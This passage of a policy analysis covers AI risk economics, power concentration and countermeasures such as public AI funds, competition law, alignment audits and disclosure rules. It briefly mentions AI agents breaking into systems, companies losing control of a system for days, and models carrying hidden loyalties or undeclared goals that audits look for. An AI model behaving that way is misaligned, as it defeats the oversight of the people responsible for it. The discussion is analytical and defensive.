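One serious fault of measuring harm by output here is that it treats extinction as lost production, although the main loss is the people. A 0.1% chance of extinction means about 8.3 million expected deaths. Valuing each life at $13.7 million puts that loss at roughly $114 trillion, or nearly a year of world output, without counting anyone born later. On this measure, the 0.1% chance of extinction outweighs the ten-year economic loss at any of these discount rates.

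The other fault is that output doesn't measure who gets the income or who holds power. If AI moved 5% of national income from workers to owners and output stayed the same, the formula would give a loss of zero. A 3% fall in output would also be much worse than it looks if it came entirely out of the incomes of the poorer half of the population. If they received 15% of all income, they would lose a fifth of their income. An analyst can give more weight to poorer people's losses, but there is no standard price for losing the power to remove a government.

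### When a slow harm counts as existential

Most discussions of existential risk assume a sudden disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view and adds an accumulative view, in which smaller harms build up until society passes a critical threshold. These harms, such as mass manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, are usually called ethical or social risks. Society might survive each one alone, but together they could leave it too weak to withstand a shock.

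Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1% chance of collapsing after a major cyberattack. If public distrust, indebted banks and dependence on one AI supplier each tripled that chance, it would rise to 2.7%. A survey that covers each risk separately could miss most of the increase, because it comes from the combination. But societies also repair themselves, which weakens the accumulative view. After the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, governments made banks hold more capital. To cause a collapse, the harms would have to build up faster than people respond to them, and nobody has shown that they will.

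Lock-in is another reason to treat political harms as existential. A bad world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment could lead to the same result without a dictator.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts the handover of decisions to AI as existential only if people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future and have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone does not meet this test, because people may still be able to reverse decisions or replace the system. The same test seems right when power passes to a few people, so concentrated power would be existential only if it lasted. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining at its peak, but the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. The Soviet Communist Party lost power after ruling for about 70 years.

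Applying the test produces a much smaller number than the Delphi study's 18%. Suppose that, if power centralisation became catastrophic by the study's definition, there was a 5% chance that it meant control of the whole world and a 10% chance that such control became permanent. The chance of lock-in would be 18% × 5% × 10%, or 0.09%. With chances of 20% and 50%, it would be 1.8%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the existential part of the risk depends mostly on two probabilities that the study did not collect.

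Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar test to extinction scenarios. An initial failure has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are good evidence that companies can lose control of a system for several days, but not that such a system could stop them from ever regaining it. The test therefore lowers estimates of both extinction and lock-in, and applying it to only one will bias the comparison.

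### Weighing growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the consumption it has reached. It should continue as long as

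g ÷ δ > v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at about 6 for today. If AI adds 10% a year to consumption and the annual risk is 1%, then g ÷ δ is 10, so continuing is worthwhile. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra income less. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income comes to matter less as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, while at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

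| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Someone with γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth, while someone with γ = 3 would accept only a 2% chance. The model is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start. Nobody knows the annual risk to within a factor of two, so the model cannot determine whether society should build advanced AI and is more useful for showing which disagreements matter.

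Jones finds that if AI also cures diseases, people with a high γ accept a much larger risk of extinction, because longer life does not lose its value as quickly as extra income does. This is the strongest economic argument for taking some risk. It holds only if AI extends lives substantially and a slower, safer approach would not produce the same cures soon afterwards.

The model treats society as a single person, so it leaves out concentrated power. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, but AI raises owners' consumption by 20% a year and workers' by 2%. For owners, g ÷ δ is 20, so under the rule they should continue for 70 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. For workers, g ÷ δ is 2, so they should refuse from the start. If the owners decide, everyone bears a risk that most people would reject. Concentrated power could therefore increase the chance of extinction,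 in addition to being a harm itself.

### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organisations change slowly. They reject the assumption that AI will soon escape human control, and think people can control AI systems with familiar methods, such as limiting what a system can access and monitoring what it does. They take inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy seriously, and expect AI to worsen such problems if institutions handle it badly.

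The evidence so far is mixed. Weak productivity growth and fairly stable employment fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the rapid improvement in hacking fits it less well. They could reply that the Hugging Face attack was an ordinary security failure that better isolation of the agents would have prevented. That may be true, but then one of the richest AI companies did not apply the familiar methods properly.

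They have also argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters have no such record or accepted theory for estimating the chance of extinction by AI. This objection applies equally to low and high estimates, and also to the Delphi study's 18% for power centralisation.

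An analyst can partly avoid the problem by calculating the probability at which a decision would change. In the worked comparison with a 3% discount rate, the extinction risk outweighs the ten-year economic loss if the probability of extinction is above about 0.08%. Counting the deaths of people alive today at $13.7 million each lowers that threshold to about 0.003%. The analyst then only has to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold, which is easier than choosing between 0.4% and 3%. But someone who thinks the probability might be anywhere from zero to 10% still won't get a clear answer.

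### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics think talk of extinction makes people neglect harms that are already happening. An editorial in *Nature* in June 2023, for example, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. If the critics are right, even an accurate warning about a small chance of extinction could do harm, because voters and governments might do less about discrimination or lost jobs.

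*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then measured their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. People in every group remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

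This is good evidence against the claim that one worry simply replaces the other in people's minds. The Delphi study also found that experts worry about both kinds of harm. When the researchers asked them to name their three greatest concerns, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks and 24% included power centralisation. (PPC Land wrongly reports that fraud came first.)

But people's responses to headlines in a survey don't show how governments act. A person can worry about two harms at once, but legislatures have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This shows that institutions sometimes drop one kind of harm to concentrate on another, but it is not a clear case of distraction by warnings of extinction, because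 the government was responding mainly to security threats. To test the critics' claim properly, researchers would have to track how legislators' time and public research money shift after prominent warnings about extinction.

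## Choosing countermeasures and checking whether they work

A countermeasure usually addresses one cause of a risk and leaves the others in place. Splitting up a dominant chip company might lower prices, but it wouldn't stop a president from having military AI built to obey him. A monthly cheque could replace lost wages without giving anyone a say in how AI companies behave. It therefore helps to decide in advance which cause a countermeasure should address and which number should change if it works.

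### Competition law and shared compute

Competition authorities can block mergers, ban contracts that shut out rivals, force a dominant firm to share something its rivals need, or split the firm up. Blocking a merger is the quickest of these. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia gave up the deal two months later.

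A precedent for forced sharing is the 1956 antitrust settlement in which the Bell telephone company agreed to license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Within the industry, Bell could still shut out competitors, so free patents were of little use to them. The same could happen if a cloud company had to share its AI models but still decided who got the chips.

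Lawsuits against monopolies are slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, won in August 2024 and obtained remedies in September 2025. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began, but by the end the judge cited competition from AI as a reason for restraint in the remedies. He made Google share some search data and barred exclusive deals, including for its Gemini assistant, but let it keep the Chrome browser. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to curb the power of large technology companies, wrote in 2025 of "major legal wins" against Google and Meta, but the government lost the Meta case that November.

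Even a quick victory would do little to restore workers' share of income, because monopoly pricing caused only 7 of the 26 percentage points they lost in the earlier example.

Governments can also buy chips and lend them to universities, start-ups and auditors. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Around then, Elon Musk's company xAI had roughly 200,000 chips at one site. A public machine of Isambard's size can help outsiders test existing models but cannot train a competing one. A much larger machine might, but the officials who allocated time on it would gain some of the power that the cloud companies lost.

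### Taxes and income support

Taxes on capital recover some of the income that moves from pay to profit. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues for a wealth tax and a universal basic income if AI replaces most work, partly because people without wages could not buy what AI produces. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's policy paper floats similar ideas, including higher capital-gains taxes on top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and a public wealth fund. OpenAI describes these as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), so they are not commitments.

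Capital is harder to tax than wages because owners can move it or dispute its value. Twelve OECD countries taxed net wealth in 1990, but only four still did in 2017. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum corporate tax of 15%, then in January 2026 exempted American multinationals from its main provisions. A government could tax computing capacity where it is located, since a data centre is harder to move than a patent, but the company might build its next data centre elsewhere.

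There is better evidence on what happens when people receive the money. In an American experiment by the nonprofit OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the second, and their employment rate was about two percentage points lower. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, although more people worked part-time. Neither result shows how people would behave if few jobs were available.

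Alaska also shows how easily a government can cut such a payment. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans still had their wages and could vote him out. A cut would be far more dangerous for citizens who lived mainly on a dividend, so the government would have the leverage over them that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### What a public AI fund would pay

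A public fund would own shares in AI companies and pass some of the returns to citizens:

annual payment per adult = value of the fund × payout rate ÷ number of adults

A fund that held 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic and paid out 5% of its value each year would give every American adult about $51 a year. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in early November 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic went public that month at $83 a share. At that price, the company was worth $1.1 trillion on existing shares, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which also counts shares it may have to issue later, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) uses the larger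 figure. On that figure, the two companies are worth $2.75 trillion together and the fund would be worth $275 billion, so it would distribute $13.75 billion a year among roughly 270 million adults.

Two actual proposals are bigger. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) each give the government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that these shares would be worth about $800 billion in total. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would take 50% of the stock of large AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that it would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that each person, including children, would receive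 more than $1,000 a year.

| Fund | Value | Per adult at 3% a year | Per adult at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $275 billion | $31 | $51 |
| Altman's plan | $800 billion | $89 | $148 |
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $778 | $1,296 |

Sanders uses the 5% rate, and 3% is roughly what Norway allows itself to spend from its oil fund. Even the largest payment in the table is small compared with the income workers could lose. One percentage point of the American labour share is worth about $330 billion a year, or $1,220 per adult, so Sanders's fund would make up for a fall of about one point. Giving every adult the $1,000 a month that OpenResearch tested would cost $3.2 trillion a year. At a 5% payout, that would require a fund of $65 trillion, about four times the combined value of the six companies in Altman's plan.

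For now, a fund holding only OpenAI and Anthropic shares would also have to sell shares, rather than use dividends, to pay anyone. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the same quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Hill and Menke calculate that selling a tenth of the $800 billion stake each year would raise $1.4 trillion over a decade if share prices rose by 10% a year. That would pay each adult an average of about $520 a year, but the payments would stop after the decade. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which now contributes more to the national budget than oil income does.

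All of these sums depend on valuations, which are unreliable. Anthropic's first trade was a third above the price at which it had sold the shares hours earlier, and prices can fall just as fast. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The Treasury would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would own half of them, so its payments would shrink too. A bigger problem would arise if AI became cheap and replaced many workers while AI companies earned little, because the fund would then pay out the least just when people most needed the money. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would be safer.

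### Whether a fund would spread power

Shareholders do not necessarily control a company. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them. Sanders wants the public to have real influence, so his bill would give the fund voting shares, and a seven-person commission nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would cast the votes.

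That commission could become a new concentration of power, a serious objection raised in the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. The president would have to choose its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, which is some protection, but seven people would still hold half the industry's stock. A fund with non-voting shares and a payment formula fixed in law would avoid the problem, but it would give up the democratic control that Sanders is seeking. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes by arguing that critics overlook their "civic dividends".

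A public stake could also weaken regulation, because a government that relied on AI profits to pay its citizens would have a reason to protect those profits. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want such a stake as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Internazionale's *L'impero statunitense colpisce ancora* (2026) argues that foreigners would bear some of the cost, because an American fund would profit from data centres on other countries' land and from chip restrictions that keep AI expensive for the rest of the world, whereas Norway's wealth came from its own seabed.

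### Audits, limits on obedience and whistleblowers

None of these economic measures would stop someone from using AI to seize a government. Alignment audits address that danger by looking for goals that a model's developer has not declared, including a hidden loyalty. 80,000 Hours considers it quite tractable to run such audits and to tighten security inside AI companies so that nobody can tamper with a model's training. Regulators could test auditors as Anthropic did in the experiment described earlier, by planting flaws in some models and counting how many each auditor finds.

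Whoever commissions an audit can usually cancel it, and 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. The auditor should therefore report to more than one body, such as a court and a legislature, so that no single official can end the inspection unnoticed.

The law could require AI systems in the police, the army and the civil service to refuse clearly illegal orders. German law has barred soldiers since 1956 from obeying orders that would mean committing a crime. People who refused orders helped defeat the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, but there is no comparable evidence for machines. Deciding what is illegal is difficult while events are still unfolding. South Korea's president, for example, claimed constitutional authority when he declared martial law in 2024. A narrower rule might be easier to build and test, such as one that bars automated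 units from acting against a parliament or a crowd until a second authority confirms the order. A leader who can rewrite the rule or retrain the system could still remove this safeguard, so it works only if other people control the training.

Whistleblowers can reveal problems that auditors never see. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17%, more than twice the share exposed by the US securities regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could also lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms in 2024 after journalists reported them.

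However strong the law, whistleblower protection only helps if an employee knows there is something to report. A company that hands its research and security to AI systems will have fewer people who could notice a secret change. Governments could require that a minimum number of people have access to the training records of the most capable models, even where automation would be cheaper.

### The conflict over access

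The measures above conflict because preventing misuse and preventing concentrated power require opposite decisions about who has access to advanced AI. If only a few trusted organisations have it, fewer criminals can misuse it and fewer developers race each other, but those organisations gain power over everyone else. Wider access makes it harder for anyone to dominate, but also makes misuse harder to prevent.

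Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of letting a dangerous system reach criminals, and a 20% chance of falling under the control of people who would use it to seize power. Suppose also that a seizure succeeds only if such people control every developer, because any developer outside their control would resist. If these events are independent, n developers give a misuse risk of 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which rises as n grows, and a takeover risk of 0.2ⁿ, which falls.

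| Developers | At least one lets a system reach criminals | All fall under the control of would-be usurpers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% | Almost zero |

The percentages are invented to illustrate a pattern. Adding a second developer removes most of the takeover risk, while each developer after that adds nearly as much misuse risk as the one before. If both harms were equally bad, two developers would be best, but someone who thought a takeover was 20 times worse than misuse would want four.

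The calculation no longer holds if one person can control all the developers at once. If a president could commandeer four companies by emergency order, the country would face the worse risk of each arrangement, a 19% chance of misuse and a 20% chance that the president takes over. Competition therefore protects against a takeover only if the companies, their chip supplies and their regulators are independent of one another.

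A single national project is the most restrictive arrangement. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Merging the American developers would end the race between them and leave one set of secrets to guard. The race with China would continue, and might speed up if China saw the project as a bid for dominance. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Forethought tentatively opposes the idea, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

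When there are several regulated firms, customers can change supplier and employees can move to a competitor. A government can also use one firm's model to check another's work, which matters if it wants to know whether its advisers are biased. However, the firms still race each other, and strict rules can protect them from newcomers who cannot afford to comply. Regulators may also come to depend on a handful of firms for expertise.

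Open release gives almost everyone access to the model and does the most to prevent a monopoly. It also gives attackers permanent access, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The benefits are still unequal, because someone with a million chips can run far more copies than someone with one. Open-weight models currently trail the frontier by about half a year, which gives defenders some time to fix weaknesses before every attacker has the same capabilities.

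While about four developers remain close in capability, the best compromise seems to be having several regulated firms and releasing models openly once defenders have had time to prepare. The case for restriction is much stronger for a model that could help someone cause an epidemic than for one that writes software, because developing a vaccine takes far longer than updating software. If one developer pulled well ahead, there would be more reason for wider access or outside control, because its competitors could no longer resist it.

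### What current laws and accords cover

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes a one-page document in which each company promises four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.

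The third layer could become useful, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor. The fourth layer is weaker where founders control the votes, as at Anthropic and Meta, because a committee may hesitate to confront people who can replace its members. On 4 October the president also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

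Several binding laws go further.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Main requirements | Whether it addresses power or distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Four layers of checks on models | No |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents | A little, through whistleblower protection and planned public compute |
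| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's AI employment law | In force since January 2026 | No discriminatory use of AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal | Distribution among workers, but not between workers and owners |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assessment of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents | Possibly, as a risk to society as a whole |

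California's law protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It defines catastrophe mainly by deaths and property damage, so an engineer who found that a model secretly favoured the chief executive might have to rely on other whistleblower laws, unless the flaw also threatened lives. The law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but only if the legislature provides the money.

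The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand information, test a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The code of practice for these rules names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include concentrated power, although a developer or the Commission could treat it as a danger to society.

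Governments therefore still rely mainly on ordinary tax and competition law to address distribution and market power, nearly all of which predates modern AI. Applying this law to AI would not always require a new statute. In November 2025, for instance, the European Commission began investigating whether to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the EU's existing rules for dominant digital platforms.

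### What the largest companies disclose

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tested whether large companies publicly acknowledge AI risks. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for keywords about AI and its risks. They then used a language model to code each matching passage against the 24 risks used in the Delphi study, and people checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

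None of the 200 companies acknowledged power centralisation, which the Delphi experts had rated among the most severe risks. In the top 100, 41% acknowledged discrimination, 35% weapons and cyberattacks, and 3% inequality and unemployment. In the same group, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none (95% interval 54% to 70%). They found no clear relationship between how severe the experts rated a risk and how many companies mentioned it.

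These results describe what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. The researchers invited corrections from 178 companies, and only 16 responded. The sample also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares at the time. Anthropic recently listed its shares, so a repeat of the study could include it.

The zero for power centralisation is not very surprising, because companies tend to report risks to their own finances, and concentrated power hurts the public while it may benefit the shareholders of whoever gains it. Voluntary disclosure will probably never reveal much about it. Compulsory disclosure has changed behaviour elsewhere. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government made them report the figures. Power has no obvious unit as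 emissions do, but regulators could ask for measurable parts of it, such as compute owned, voting rights, government contracts and the capabilities of unreleased models.

### Indicators that would change the assessment

Four indicators cover most of the economic and political chain. The thresholds below are judgements, meant mainly to stop analysts from reinterpreting each new figure to fit their existing opinions.

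| Indicator | Latest figure | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, US nonfarm business series | 53.0% | Below 50% for a year, by 2029 | Above 56% for a year |
| Largest owner's share of AI compute | About 25% | Above 40% | Below 20% |
| Labour's part of US federal revenue, on RAND's method | About 65% | Below 60% | Steady near 65% as AI use spreads |
| Time between internal use of a model and public access | No reliable public figure | More than six months | Under two months, confirmed by outsiders |

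A fall of three points in the labour share by 2029 would be about five times as fast as the average decline since 1960. It would suggest that AI was a cause only if the share fell within the industries that use AI most. An analyst should also use the same official series throughout, because switching to the one based on gross domestic income would immediately push the measured fall past the three-point threshold.

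One owner with 40% of AI compute would contribute 1,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, close to the agencies' threshold of 1,800. Who the owner is matters as much as the size of its share, because a cloud company that rents its chips to several competing developers has less power than one that keeps them for its own models.

Labour's share of tax revenue will fall slowly. At the rough tax rates implied by RAND's figures, it reaches the 60% threshold only when the economy-wide labour share has dropped from 49.6% to about 43%. A successful capital tax would also push it below the threshold, even though the tax is meant to help. The danger is greater if most of the new revenue comes from a few AI companies that can threaten to withhold it, so the number of large taxpayers should be tracked alongside labour's share of revenue.

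The gap between internal and public models is the most important of the four for judging a takeover, and the hardest to measure. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. If a company's internal models were further ahead of its public ones than that, outsiders couldn't tell from published tests who was ahead. Companies already use some models before releasing them, so regulators could require each developer to tell an independent evaluator when it starts using a more capable model internally, and let the evaluator publish the length of the gap without revealing how the model works.
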